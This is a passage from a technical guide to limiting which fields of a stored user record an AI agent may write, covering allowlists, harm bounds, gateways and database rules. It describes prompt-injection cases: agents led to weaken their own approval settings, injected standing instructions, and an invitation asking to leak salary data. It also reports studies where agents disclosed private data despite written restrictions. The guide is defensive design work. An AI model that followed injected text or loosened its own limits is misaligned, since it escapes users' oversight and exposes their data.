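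The standing list is then `language`, `timezone`, `meeting_length`, `dietary_needs` and `notes`. Its bound is 1 + 2 + 1 + 6 + 5, or 15 out of 300. This bound covers only what the agent can do without anyone's approval, so it excludes harmful changes that the user approves by mistake.

### Four classes of field

The agent can write the first four fields freely, as long as the values meet the value rules. Code can check a time zone against a fixed list and a meeting length against a sensible range, and the user can usually correct a wrong value before it does much harm.

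Of the four, `dietary_needs` fits this class least well. If nobody checks the stored value before serving food, it belongs with the fields that need confirmation. The developer could also let the agent add an allergy freely but make it ask before removing one, because leaving out a real allergy is much more dangerous than listing one the user doesn't have.

A developer can't list every acceptable value for `notes`, so this field has its own class. The software stores each note with a label recording that the agent wrote it and where the information came from. When the software later passes the notes to the model, it presents them as information, not as orders from the user. The model may follow a note anyway, so the label doesn't reduce the field's reach in the calculation.

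The agent proposes values for `home_address`, `trusted_contacts`, `mail_forwarding` and `saved_payees`, and the user confirms them. Users generally know their own address and the names of their friends, so they have a fair chance of spotting a mistake. The confirmation shouldn't depend on `approval_mode`, because a user who has turned off questions about small payments hasn't agreed to let the agent add payees without asking.

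There is a good argument for treating `mail_forwarding` more strictly, since its bound of 300 is as high as that of `login_email`. Most of that bound comes from forwarded password-reset messages. If the mail server never forwards them, the field's own score of 40 is a better guide, and requiring confirmation seems reasonable. A developer who can't prevent that forwarding should probably block the agent from writing to the field.

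The agent never writes `login_email`, `standing_instructions` or `approval_mode`, but the user can still change them on a settings page. `login_email` is excluded because one mistaken approval could make the user lose the account, while letting the agent change it would save them perhaps one visit to that page in ten years.

With the invented counts, the agent makes 1,700 of the 1,833 writes without asking the user. The user confirms about seven changes a year and makes about six on the settings page.

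### Why the agent should not write its own settings

`standing_instructions` has the lowest ratio of the seven fields left off the list, but its rule is stricter than the one for `trusted_contacts` because `standing_instructions` and `approval_mode` govern the agent itself. The harm bound assumes that the limits on the agent stay in place. If the agent can write to `approval_mode`, one bad write could remove those limits. A change to `standing_instructions` is less direct but can last just as long. The model receives that text at the start of every session as an order from the user, so one injected sentence could steer the agent for months after the agent read the web page that contained it.

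Asking the user to approve changes works less well for these fields than for an address. By approving one change to `approval_mode`, the user gives up many later chances to refuse. A new standing instruction, such as "treat messages from the building manager as urgent", may also look harmless because few people could predict everything an agent will do with it.

A user who tells an agent to decline early meetings from now on expects it to remember, but under the strict rule the agent can't save that instruction itself. It can draft the wording and link to the settings page, where the user has to save the change. If the agent can operate the user's browser, the page should also require something the agent doesn't have, such as a fingerprint.

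Coding agents have made the choice of which fields an agent may change a practical question, because their own settings are ordinary files on the computers where they work. Willison (2025) recounts in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* the security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that a prompt injection could lead a coding assistant to weaken its own approval settings. Several vendors now protect these files, though not all in the same way.

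According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, can by default edit the folder it is working in, but can only read the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders inside it and everything they contain. For users who define custom permissions, OpenAI's *Permissions* recommends extending a built-in set so that these protections carry over. The `.codex` folder then stays read-only unless the user explicitly overrides the rule.

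Since a September 2025 update, GitHub's Copilot agent in the code editor VS Code asks the user for confirmation before it changes certain files, and the user can configure which ones (GitHub, 2025).

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handles protected files differently depending on the mode the user has chosen. The aim is to prevent accidental damage to the project's history and the agent's own configuration.

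| Mode | What happens when the agent tries to write to a protected file |
| --- | --- |
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | The software asks the user |
| Auto | A second model, called the classifier, decides |
| Only pre-approved actions | The software refuses |
| Bypass permissions | The software allows the write |

According to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code now usually start in auto mode. By default, then, a classifier model often decides whether the agent may change its own configuration. This is more convenient than asking the user but less dependable than fixed code. Users who want a firmer rule can start a restricted session, in which the classifier can't approve these changes.

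A short denylist is a useful backup to the allowlist. Claude Code checks for protected files before it reads the user's list of pre-approved actions, so a careless entry in that list can't allow changes to those files. The developer of the twelve-field record can copy this order by writing the three forbidden keys into the code and checking them first. If a colleague later adds `approval_mode` to the allowlist by mistake, the agent still can't write to it.

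Anthropic also makes exceptions inside the protected folder. In ordinary sessions, the agent can write to the text files that hold its memories, even though they are stored near its settings. The invented record makes a similar distinction between `notes` and `standing_instructions`, but the distinction works only if other software treats the two fields differently. If a program copies `notes` into the agent's instructions, the agent can change its own instructions by editing `notes`.

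Protecting the settings from one tool may not be enough. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that asking for approval of sensitive edits doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools, and that modes that approve actions automatically can skip the request. Willison adds that agents on the same computer may be able to change each other's settings. In the invented record, the bill-paying agent should therefore have no more access to `standing_instructions` than the assistant does.

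### When someone adds a new field

Firestore, a Google database service, supports both allowlists and denylists. Google illustrates them with a restaurant listing. A denylist could stop users from changing the average score and the number of ratings, while an allowlist could let them change only the name, location, city, address, opening hours and cuisine. If a developer later adds a telephone number, the denylist lets anyone who can edit the listing change it, but the allowlist blocks the edit until someone adds the new field to the rule. For this reason, Google describes allowlists as generally more secure.

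A developer who forgets to update the allowlist only stops users from correcting a telephone number, but forgetting to update a denylist can do far more harm. If the new field in the invented record were `recovery_phone`, which holds the number that receives codes for getting back into a locked account, the harm bound could rise from 15 to more than 300.

In 2026, the developers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, replaced their hand-maintained denylist with a short allowlist because the denylist had not kept up with the agent's settings (GitHub Advisory Database, *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, 2026).

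According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the tool that had accepted those changes can now read the settings but not write to them. The agent has to request other lasting changes through a separate tool, which turns each request into one of a set of defined operations. In restricted sessions, a person must approve the change. Under the default, called Full Access, OpenClaw applies permitted changes without asking. Defined operations are easier to check than free edits to a settings file, but a user on the default setting isn't asked to confirm changes, as the invented record requires for its riskier fields.

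### Single keys, prefixes, blocks and stores

Listing keys individually gives the developer the most control, and a list of twelve is easy enough to review. Reviewing the list is harder when a record has hundreds of fields, and some agents create new keys as they work. Developers often group keys and set permissions for each group, which is more convenient but gives every field in a group the same permissions.

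One way to group keys is by the start of their names. Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, gives certain prefixes a meaning, as Google's *State* explains:

| Prefix | Who shares the value | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | One session | As long as the stored session |
| `user:` | All of one user's sessions in the application | Across sessions |
| `app:` | All users of the application | Across sessions |
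| `temp:` | The agents working on one request | Until the request is complete |

Values under `user:` and `app:` survive a restart only if the developer has chosen permanent storage. The prefixes control scope and lifetime, but they are not write permissions. If a developer let an agent write every key that begins with `user:`, the agent could change `user:login_email` as well as `user:language`, along with any `user:` key added later. A separate prefix for writable fields, such as `agent_may_write:`, would be safer, provided that only the developer can decide which existing fields carry it.

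The prefixes still help the developer estimate harm. A bad `temp:` value disappears when the request ends, while a bad `app:` value can affect every user. Google's examples of `app:` values include a discount code and the address of an outside service. The developer should also check which keys appear in the agent's instructions, because an agent that can write to one of those keys can change part of its own instructions. The toolkit lets a developer put a key's name in curly braces inside an instruction, and it replaces the name with the stored value before calling the model.

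Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, divides memory into blocks. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, each block has a label, a description, a text value and a size limit, and the platform places the blocks at the start of the agent's prompt. Unlike with an allowlist, an agent can change any block by default, and the developer must mark a block read-only to prevent the memory tools from modifying it.

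The read-only setting applies to the whole block and, according to Letta's *Shared memory*, to every agent that uses it. The same page suggests having several agents read a block of user preferences while one background agent maintains it. Marking that block read-only would also stop the background agent from updating it, so the developer has to restrict the other agents some other way.

Letta's read-only setting suits fields that no agent should change. The developer of the example record could put `standing_instructions` and `approval_mode` in a read-only block and let the settings page update the block through Letta's API. But `timezone` would have to go elsewhere, since the agent needs to write to it.

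Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, keeps memory in stores, which are collections of text documents that the agent sees as folders. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the developer chooses read-only or read-write access when attaching a store to a session, and that the file system rejects writes to a read-only store. Because access is set for each attachment, two agents can have different access to the same store. The background agent that Letta's setting would block could have write access while the others only read. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a read-only store for a whole organisation alongside a writable store for each user.

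Read-write is again the default, so the developer has to remember to restrict each store. A session can have at most eight stores, so the twelve fields can't each have their own. The invented record would need only two, a writable store for the five fields on the standing list and a read-only store for the rest. When the user confirms a new payee, ordinary code outside the agent's session would save it.

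Stores and blocks both work best when the developer sorts the fields by permission before grouping them. Grouping by subject first could produce a "contact details" group that contains both `home_address`, which the agent may propose changes to, and `login_email`, which it must never touch.

### When there is no single smallest permission

Least privilege means granting the smallest set of permissions that gets the job done. When an allowlist names individual keys, there is usually only one such set. If a task needs to write `timezone` and `meeting_length`, the smallest sufficient allowlist contains only those two keys, and any other sufficient list adds keys the task doesn't need.

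When a service grants permissions only for groups of fields, the permission covering the fewest fields may not have the lowest harm bound. Suppose a service offers only two permissions. One covers `timezone`, `meeting_length`, `dietary_needs` and `notes`, and the other covers `timezone`, `meeting_length` and `trusted_contacts`. Either is enough for the task, and neither contains the other. The second covers fewer fields, but its harm bound is 18, compared with 14 for the first.

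*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measures how often a task has no unique minimum set of permissions, using the tables Google and Microsoft publish to show which permissions allow which operations. The study covers 23,852 operations in Google's services and 22,305 entries in the table for Microsoft Graph, the interface to services such as Outlook and Teams. In the paper, a set's footprint is everything its permissions allow. A set is sufficient if its footprint includes every operation the task needs. A sufficient set is minimal if no other sufficient set has a footprint strictly inside its own. A task has no unique minimum when two or more minimal sets have different footprints.

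| Permissions | Tasks examined | Share with no unique minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, acting for a user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft, application acting as itself | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft, acting for a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, operations on one type of resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Microsoft's rate is roughly ten times Google's, which Xu attributes to Google's finer-grained permissions. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so the percentages don't measure how often agents encounter the problem in practice. The figure for personal accounts is also based on very few tasks.

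In one example, a minimal permission for reading information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. Another allows 565 operations, but only 61 of them change anything. Which permission is smaller depends on whether the concern is how many operations an agent can perform or how many changes it can make. Xu compared such pairs by the number of operations, writes and services, and by whether they included administrative functions. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, at least two of these measures gave conflicting results about which permission was smaller.

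A single risk rating isn't enough to choose between permissions either. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. Two permissions that each suffice for managing a certain kind of access grant are both rated 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other reaches 11. In the two larger groups of Microsoft tasks, the ratings tied for 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs where neither permission contained the other. They also tied for about 61% of pairs where one permission was plainly smaller, so much of the problem is that four levels are too few to tell permissions apart.

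A designer who controls the groups can add a smaller one. Any two sufficient groups both contain the fields the task needs, so the fields they share also form a sufficient group. In the invented example, that group contains only `timezone` and `meeting_length`, with a bound of 3.

If another company defines the permissions, the designer has to choose among those it offers. The designer can safely discard any permission that another one matches or beats on every measure. Choosing among the rest involves a trade-off, so the designer should decide which risk matters most and record the reason. For writes to a user record, the harm bound is a better guide than the number of fields, because it reflects what a change to each field can cause.

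Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission, which works better than leaving the choice to the agent. Xu gave six leading models a mixture of minimal and larger permissions for 285 Microsoft tasks and asked them to pick the one that granted the least additional authority. They picked a minimal permission in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

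In a related test where every option was minimal, the models chose the permission with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names, and 79.9% when they also saw how many operations each allowed. A person approving a permission presumably needs that information too, and would be better served by a list of what the agent could change than by a name such as `Directory.ReadWrite.All`.

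The same choice can arise with single keys when a task can be done in more than one way. An agent asked to keep the user's accountant informed about invoices could propose adding the accountant to `trusted_contacts` or turning on `mail_forwarding`. Neither field contains the other, but the harm bound is 15 for `trusted_contacts` and 300 for `mail_forwarding`. The developer should choose `trusted_contacts` when listing the writes each task needs, before taking the union, so that a more dangerous field isn't added to the allowlist just because it would also have worked.

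## Enforcing the list when a write is made

The example assistant now has a standing list of five fields: `language`, `timezone`, `meeting_length`, `dietary_needs` and `notes`. The list limits harm only if software checks every write against it. Developers put that check in several places, and in some of them it stops working once an attacker steers the agent.

### Where the list can live

The easiest place to put the list is in the instructions the model reads at the start of each session, as a sentence such as "change only these five fields." A model will usually comply, but nothing stops a forbidden write if it doesn't. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a prompt cannot enforce a policy, because enforcement requires a separate control that can refuse the call and record the decision. The review says training models to respect authorization is still useful,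 since a model that proposes fewer forbidden writes leaves fewer for the control to catch.

The developer can also put the list in the tool's input schema, the formal description of the arguments a tool accepts. The schema for the example record would name only the five permitted keys. Many tools use JSON Schema, which accepts extra keys unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to `false`. Code also has to check each call against the schema, because otherwise the schema is only text for the model to read. That code often runs in the same program as the agent. It can then stop a model that has followed an injected instruction from writing to other keys, but an attacker who controls the program can skip the check.

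A gateway is a separate program between the agent and the database. The agent sends its proposed writes to the gateway, and only the gateway has the database password. An attacker who controls the agent's software can send the gateway any request, but the gateway will still reject writes to keys that aren't on the list. The database can also enforce the list by letting the agent's account change only certain fields, which restricts writes that bypass the gateway.

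| Where the list is | If injected text steers the model | If an attacker controls the agent's software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | May stop some writes | Stops nothing |
| Input schema | Stops unlisted keys if code checks every call | Stops nothing if the check runs in that software |
| Gateway | Stops unlisted keys | Stops unlisted keys if the agent has no other route to the data |
| Database | Stops unlisted keys | Stops unlisted keys if the agent can use only its own restricted account |

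A check close to the model has more information about the task, but a check close to the data is harder to bypass. *Authorization Architectures* illustrates this with a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A check in the email tool can detect the outside address, but it can't determine whether the user asked for the message. The program that runs the agent can determine this if it tracks where each piece of text came from. Only a check at the email service can stop a message that bypasses that program.

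A key allowlist can be enforced close to the data with little loss. To refuse a write to `login_email`, the check needs to know only which agent is making the request, whose record it is and which fields would change. A gateway has this information, and a database can have it too if each agent has its own account. A sensible design therefore enforces the list in the gateway and again in the database. Including the list in the schema and the instructions as well helps a cooperative agent avoid attempting writes that will fail.

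### An allowlist that exists only as text

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent receives an allowlist only as text to read. The agents filled in web forms, so the list covered the fields an agent could submit to a website, not the fields it could change in a stored record. They applied for a job, returned a purchase, booked travel and completed a medical intake form. In each case, the user's summary lacked one required detail, which the agent could find in private documents or account pages that the user had not authorized it to look in. The website also encouraged the agent to add optional information.

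In the strictest version, the prompt instructed the agent to first read a document of restrictions along with the summary. For the job application, this document allowed the agent to submit only the candidate's name, a contact email, a short professional summary and three interview times. It also listed prohibited fields and required the agent to leave a field blank if the permitted sources didn't contain the answer.

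The restrictions reduced disclosure, but agents still broke them and completed fewer tasks. The share of runs that completed the task without unauthorized disclosure rose from 10.3% to 23.3%. The share that completed the task, with or without such disclosure, fell from 52.8% to 29.8%. The paper also gives 41.1% as the starting figure, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

By these figures, about 22% of the tasks completed under the restrictions still involved an unauthorized disclosure. The paper's introduction gives this share as 77%, but that number seems to be the share of all runs that either failed to complete the task or involved an unauthorized disclosure.

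The effect varied between tasks. On the medical form, the restrictions eliminated disclosure, but the completion rate fell from 41.7% to about 30%, and agents still opened private records, though they no longer submitted the contents. On the travel booking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 stopped completing the task because they entered placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields. On the job application, Sonnet 4.6 was the only model with a high completion rate, and it disclosed about as much with the restrictions as without them.

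Cheong and colleagues then added a check outside the agent. Just before submission, a separate model, GPT-5.5, compared the form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose content didn't come from the summary. They tested the check with three models on all four tasks, without the written restrictions. The average score for disclosing too much about the user fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the completion rate stayed at 65.0%. Nearly all the remaining leaks came from required fields, which the check did not clear. For example, GPT-5.4 put an employer's name in the required field for professional experience.

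A key allowlist for stored data is easier to check than these forms because ordinary code can compare field names, whereas deciding whether a sentence came from a summary takes judgement.

### The check, step by step

The following pseudocode shows the check as a gateway might run it.

```
handle_write(request):
    agent, user = identify(request.credential)
    changes     = normalize_keys(request.changes)

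    start transaction
        old = read_and_lock(request.record)
        if old.owner is not user:                    refuse

        new     = copy of old with changes applied
        touched = keys added, removed or given a new value

        if any touched key is not on allowlist[agent]:   refuse
        if any new value breaks its value rule:          refuse

        save new
        log agent, user, touched keys, "saved"
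    commit

refuse:
    cancel the transaction
    log agent, user, requested keys, reason
    return an error that names the problem
```

The gateway identifies the agent and the user from a credential that the service issued when the session began. It never relies on a name in the model's output, because an injected instruction could put someone else's name there.

The gateway then confirms that the record belongs to that user. The allowlist can't check this, because `timezone` is a permitted key no matter whose record it is in. In the tool call shown earlier, the model supplied the record's identifier, `user-2087`, and could have gotten it wrong. A safer tool would omit that argument and have the gateway take the identifier from the credential.

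Normalizing a key means converting it to one standard form, for instance by removing stray spaces and making all letters lowercase, so that `TimeZone` becomes `timezone`. The gateway should normalize each key once and use the result for both the check and the save. Otherwise, it might save a key it never checked. If two keys in a request have the same name after normalization, the gateway should refuse the request, because different programs may keep different values.

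The gateway next works out what the record would look like after the change and compares it with the stored version. Every key that the request would add, remove or give a new value must be on the list. Deletions count because a missing value can do as much harm as a wrong one. For example, if the payment code treats a missing `approval_mode` as "don't ask", deleting that field turns off confirmation.

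After the key check, the gateway applies the value rules, and it saves the record only if every part of the request passes. If it saved only some of the changes, the agent would have to work out which ones. Suppose a user says, "I've moved to Tokyo," and the agent tries to change `timezone` and `home_address` together. The address needs the user's confirmation, so the gateway refuses both changes and returns an error that identifies the address. The agent can then resend the time zone alone and ask the user about the address.

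The gateway reads, compares and saves within one database transaction, a group of steps that succeeds or fails as a unit. It also locks the record so no other program can change it between the comparison and the save. A refusal cancels the transaction and erases any log entry made within it, so the gateway has to log refusals separately. These entries are worth keeping because the assistant never has a reason to write to `login_email`, and even one attempt is a sign that something has gone wrong.

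### Comparing old and new records in Firestore

Firestore shows why the check has to compare the two versions of the record. It belongs to Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. Developers write security rules for it that accept or reject each request from an app. Inside a rule, `resource.data` is the stored document and `request.resource.data` is the document as it would look after the request. A developer might try to limit the assistant to the five permitted fields like this:

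```
allow update: if request.resource.data.keys()
  .hasOnly(['language', 'timezone', 'meeting_length',
            'dietary_needs', 'notes']);
```

This works when an app creates a document, because every key comes from the request. It doesn't work for updates because, as Firebase's guide to field-level rules explains, the finished document also contains all the fields that the request didn't change. If the agent changes only `timezone`, the finished record still has twelve keys, including seven that are not on the list, so the rule rejects the update.

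The correct rule looks only at the keys that differ between the two versions:

```
allow update: if request.resource.data.diff(resource.data)
  .affectedKeys()
  .hasOnly(['language', 'timezone', 'meeting_length',
            'dietary_needs', 'notes']);
```

According to Firebase, `affectedKeys()` returns the keys that exist only in the new version, those that exist only in the old version, and those whose values differ. Here is how the two rules treat three updates to the example record:

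| Update | Rule on the finished document's keys | Rule on the keys that differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change `timezone` | Refuses | Allows |
| Change `login_email` | Refuses | Refuses |
| Delete the seven fields that aren't on the list | Allows | Refuses |

The last case is the most dangerous. After the deletion, the finished document contains only the five permitted keys, so the faulty rule accepts it. A developer who tested the rule only by trying to change `login_email` would conclude that it worked. The refused time zone would show up on the first day of use, but the flaw that allows the deletion could go unnoticed until someone attempted one.

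Firestore's rules accept or reject an edit as a whole, with no extra code from the developer. They cannot save the permitted fields and leave out the rest.

### The same list in PostgreSQL, DynamoDB and Google's APIs

In PostgreSQL, a widely used database that stores records as rows and fields as columns, an administrator can give an account permission to update particular columns:

```
GRANT UPDATE (language, timezone, meeting_length,
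              dietary_needs, notes)
  ON user_records TO assistant;
```

PostgreSQL checks which columns a command names, not whether their values would change. It therefore rejects a command that sets `login_email` to its current value, which the Firestore rule would allow. The grant only adds permissions, so it has no effect if the account can already update the whole table. Revoking permission for one column doesn't restrict such an account either, so the administrator has to revoke the table-wide permission and then grant the five columns. The grant applies to every row, so a separate row-level policy has to limit the agent to its own user's record.

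DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, calls fields attributes. Its access policies can include a condition, `dynamodb:Attributes`, that lists the attributes a request may involve. Another condition, `dynamodb:LeadingKeys`, can limit requests to records whose main identifier matches the user. An agent with a list of five attributes should have only `UpdateItem`, which changes the named attributes and leaves the others alone. `PutItem` replaces the whole record and deletes any attribute that the request leaves out.

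Many Google APIs use an update mask, a list of the fields that a request is meant to change. If the mask contains only `timezone`, the service ignores any other field in the request. This prevents accidental changes, but it isn't a permission, because the caller writes the mask. A compromised agent could put `login_email` in it, so the gateway has to compare the mask with the allowlist. In that comparison, it has to treat a missing mask as every field that has a value in the request and an asterisk as the whole record, because Google's API design guidelines define them that way. If the mask names a field and the request gives no value for it, the service clears the field.

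### Permissions on a tree of resources

Each of these rules protects one database, but an agent may reach the same data through several tools and through web pages. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data itself, so one permission applies however the agent reaches it.

In AC4A, each application arranges its resources as a tree. A calendar could have years at the top, then months, then days. A permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading June 2026. Each application defines its own actions, usually read, write and create. A permission on one part of the tree also covers everything beneath it, so permission to read 2026 includes permission to read June.

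When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. For each action, AC4A starts with everything the call needs and subtracts what the user's grants for that action cover, one grant at a time. If nothing remains, it moves on to the next action. AC4A allows the call only if nothing remains for any action.

Suppose an agent asks to read a calendar from June 29 to July 2, 2026. The user has granted permission to read June and to create events in July, and the application rounds dates up to whole months.

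```
Needed for reading:          June 2026, July 2026
Subtract "read June 2026":   July 2026
No other read permissions:   July 2026 remains, so refuse
```

Permission to create events in July doesn't include permission to read them, because AC4A checks each action separately. It shows the user the permission still needed, which here is to read July's events. If the application had set permissions by day instead of by month, the user could have granted read access to only July 1 and 2.

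Each application also supplies the function that does the subtraction. This function must never return anything outside the original need, and it must never subtract more than a grant covers. Sharma and Grossman say the first condition is enough to keep the check safe, but a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it, and AC4A would then approve every request.

In the example record, the assistant's permission to change the time zone would be the pair `User(2087)::Field(timezone)` and `write`. The developer should grant each of the five fields this way rather than granting `User(2087)` as a whole. In Sharma and Grossman's design, existing permissions extend to new parts of the tree, which they present as an advantage. In their example, permission for a day would automatically cover a new entry for working hours. For a user record, this would let an agent with permission for the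 whole record write to `recovery_phone` as soon as someone added that field.

Sharma and Grossman write that AC4A cannot ensure "that the *correct* action is performed", only that every action is within the agent's permissions. For example, an agent asked to find room for a meeting might delete other events. It can't do that without write permission, but if the user has granted write permission for the day so that the agent can move a meeting, AC4A won't stop it from deleting one.

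The AC4A paper says that access control doesn't directly address prompt injection or a model's factual errors. It also says that access control depends on people granting the right permissions and describing the resources correctly. If a calendar's function reports that a call reads only January when it also reads part of February, AC4A will check permission for January alone. Permitted data can also reveal something about forbidden data. An agent that may read only this week's calendar can guess part of next week's if an event is labeled "weekly".

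### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, a central policy applies to every program, and no program can exempt itself. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents in a system called SEAgent. Its rules concern the path that information takes, which a key allowlist does not check.

The developer first labels each tool by whether it works on local, external or physical things, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are private or unverified. As the agent works on a request, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to one another. Before each tool call, SEAgent looks for a rule that matches a path in the graph. Depending on the rule, it blocks the call, allows it or asks the user.

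One SEAgent rule blocks tools that make sensitive changes if the agent has already received unverified outside information. In the earlier restaurant example, this rule could have blocked the change to `language`, since the agent had just read an unverified page. It would also block some useful writes that a user requested, such as changing the time zone to match a conference location the agent had just looked up.

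SEAgent can't replace a key allowlist. Its labels apply to whole tools, so `update_record` would have a single sensitivity label even though the invented harm scores of its fields range from 1 to 80. A developer could write rules about the tool's arguments or build separate tools for the riskier fields. But SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so its rules behave like a denylist and a mistake in one can leave a gap. For example, one rule printed in the paper has the label "integrality" where the paper's list of labels has "integrity". This is probably only a misprint, but if an error like this kept a rule from ever matching, the rule would offer no protection.

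The policy is also not fully mandatory, despite its name. When SEAgent asks the user about a call, the user can choose to always allow that pattern. In Ji and colleagues' design, SEAgent saves this answer as a new rule that takes priority over the general ones, so a single careless answer can permanently override a block.

### Common faults and how they show

Some tools require the model to send back the whole record with the requested change included. The model has to reproduce every other field exactly, and it may alter one or leave it out. It may also be working from an old copy and undo changes the user has since made on the settings page. The usual sign of either problem is that fields go blank or return to earlier values when nobody asked to change them. If the gateway compares the submitted record with the stored one, it will refuse writes that alter protected fields, and these refusals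 are puzzling because nobody requested those changes. A tool that accepts only the changed fields avoids both the copying errors and the overwrites from old copies.

Nested objects (fields that contain other fields) can make a key check too coarse. If `timezone` and `login_email` were both inside a field called `settings`, comparing only the outermost keys would show that `settings` had changed, but not which field inside it. The developer would have to permit changes to both or neither. Log entries that list only `settings` are a warning sign of this problem. The check should compare the innermost fields and use full names such as `settings.timezone`.

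Some keys have a special meaning in the programming language. *When MCP Trust Boundaries Break* (Olchikov, 2026) describes a tool for updating users in Broken Crystals, an application that demonstrates security flaws. The tool correctly picks out the permitted fields, including name, email and phone number. But it also processes `__proto__`, a key that lets one JavaScript object inherit properties from another. A caller can use it to add an administrator role to the object the tool returns. The harm depends on whether other software uses that object to decide what someone may do.

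This fault shows up as properties that are not on the list. The example comes from a demonstration application built by a company that sells security testing, so it doesn't show how common the fault is in real products. The gateway can prevent the fault by copying only the listed keys into a new, empty object and discarding the original.

An assistant can bypass a correct check if it has a second route to the data, such as a tool that runs any database command or a browser in which the user is signed in to the settings page. Firestore has a second route that developers can easily overlook. Its security rules apply to requests from web and mobile apps, but server code normally connects with an administrator's credential and bypasses them. Agents often run on servers, so the rule shown earlier might never apply to them. The clearest sign of a second route is a change in the record that doesn't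 appear in the gateway's log.

In the browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to use. Any part that the developer has not connected to a permission stays visible, so a new button on the settings page would be available to the agent until someone updated the configuration.

Services sometimes drop refused keys without reporting it. When a request contains `timezone` and `login_email`, such a service saves the time zone, discards the email address and reports success. Rails normally drops unlisted parameters this way. The stored address is safe, but the agent may tell the user that it has changed, and the user may then close the old mailbox and lose access to the account. One sign of this problem is a user insisting that the agent confirmed a change that isn't in the record. Returning an error prevents the problem and also puts the attempt in the log.

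Finally, several agents may share one credential. Suppose the assistant and the bill-paying agent use the same database account, which can write to `saved_payees` because the bill-paying agent needs to. The database can't tell the two agents apart, so it has to accept the same write from the assistant. Unless another check blocks the write, the limit on the harm the assistant can do rises from 15 to 75. The log shows that the shared account added a payee, but not which agent did so. The developer also can't cut off one agent without cutting off the other.

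Agents that share a computer can cause a similar problem. In October 2026, Ancell reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* that agents sharing one cloud computer had exposed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending in the company's Slack. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), a user's bots share a cloud computer by design and can sign in to the user's apps and websites.

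A write allowlist would not have prevented this leak. But if one agent can use an account that another has signed in to, it may be able to change data there as well as read it. The developer can prevent this by giving each agent its own credential and keeping its signed-in sessions where the other agents can't use them.

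## Controlling what is written into a permitted field

A gateway that enforces the key allowlist will still save a harmful value under a permitted key. The agent can delete the user's peanut allergy from `dietary_needs`, which could lead to a dangerous meal. It can also copy an instruction from a web page into `notes`, then read it in a later session and obey it.

A value rule can catch the deleted allergy, but for notes the developer has to rely more on where the text came from and what the agent may do after reading it.

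### Value rules for the structured fields

A value rule can limit a value's type, range, length or choices, or require a format, such as a date pattern. The developer can also limit how often a field may change, which stops an agent stuck in a loop and slows down a compromised one.

These rules would suit the five fields on the standing list:

| Key | What the rule accepts | Most changes in a day | A write it stops |
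| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `language` | A language the assistant supports | 5 | "French, and keep replies vague" |
| `timezone` | A name from the standard time zone database | 5 | "Lisbon time" |
| `meeting_length` | A whole number of minutes from 5 to 480 | 5 | 1,800, from confusing minutes with seconds |
| `dietary_needs` | Up to 30 entries, each with a type and an item from fixed lists | 10 | Removing an allergy without asking |
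| `notes` | Plain text of up to 300 characters per note | 20 | A whole pasted article |

The daily limits are invented, but they leave plenty of room for a user who saves about three notes a week.

Limiting `language` to a fixed set of values catches spelling mistakes and also protects the agent's instructions. Software will probably insert the value into those instructions, in a sentence such as "Reply in French." If the field accepted any text, whoever controlled it could add further instructions to that sentence, whereas every value in the fixed set is harmless there.

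As the restaurant example showed, a valid value can still be wrong. Value rules catch more mistakes than attacks, because an attacker can pick the most harmful value the rule accepts. The developer should score the field's harm by that value. A rate limit doesn't lower the score much if a single bad write can do the damage.

For `dietary_needs`, the rule has to consider the old value as well as the new one. An empty list of allergies is a perfectly good value for someone who has none, but it is dangerous if the previous list contained peanuts. The gateway already has both versions of the record, so it can compare them:

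```
check_dietary_needs(old, new):
    if new is missing or has over 30 entries:     refuse
    for each entry in new:
        if entry.type is not on the list of types: refuse
        if entry.item is not on the list of items: refuse

    removed = allergies in old that are not in new
    if removed is not empty:                      ask the user
    otherwise:                                    accept
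```

Suppose the stored value is a peanut allergy, and the agent tries to replace it with "vegetarian" while booking dinner for a guest. The new entry is valid, but the new list omits the allergy, so the gateway asks the user whether to remove the allergy. The gateway would also ask for confirmation if the agent tried to change the entry's type from "allergy" to "preference". With this rule, the harm score of 6 no longer depends on every restaurant asking about allergies again before serving food.

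The rule can't detect an allergy that the agent failed to record or recorded wrongly. If the user mentions sesame and the agent saves "soya", the gateway accepts it. The assistant should therefore show the user the saved text from the database, not the model's account of it.

### Why free text resists value rules

A false note can pass the same checks on type, length and format as a true one. A word filter doesn't help much either. A developer might block notes that contain "always", since instructions often use the word, but this would also block a legitimate note such as "always gets cold on planes".

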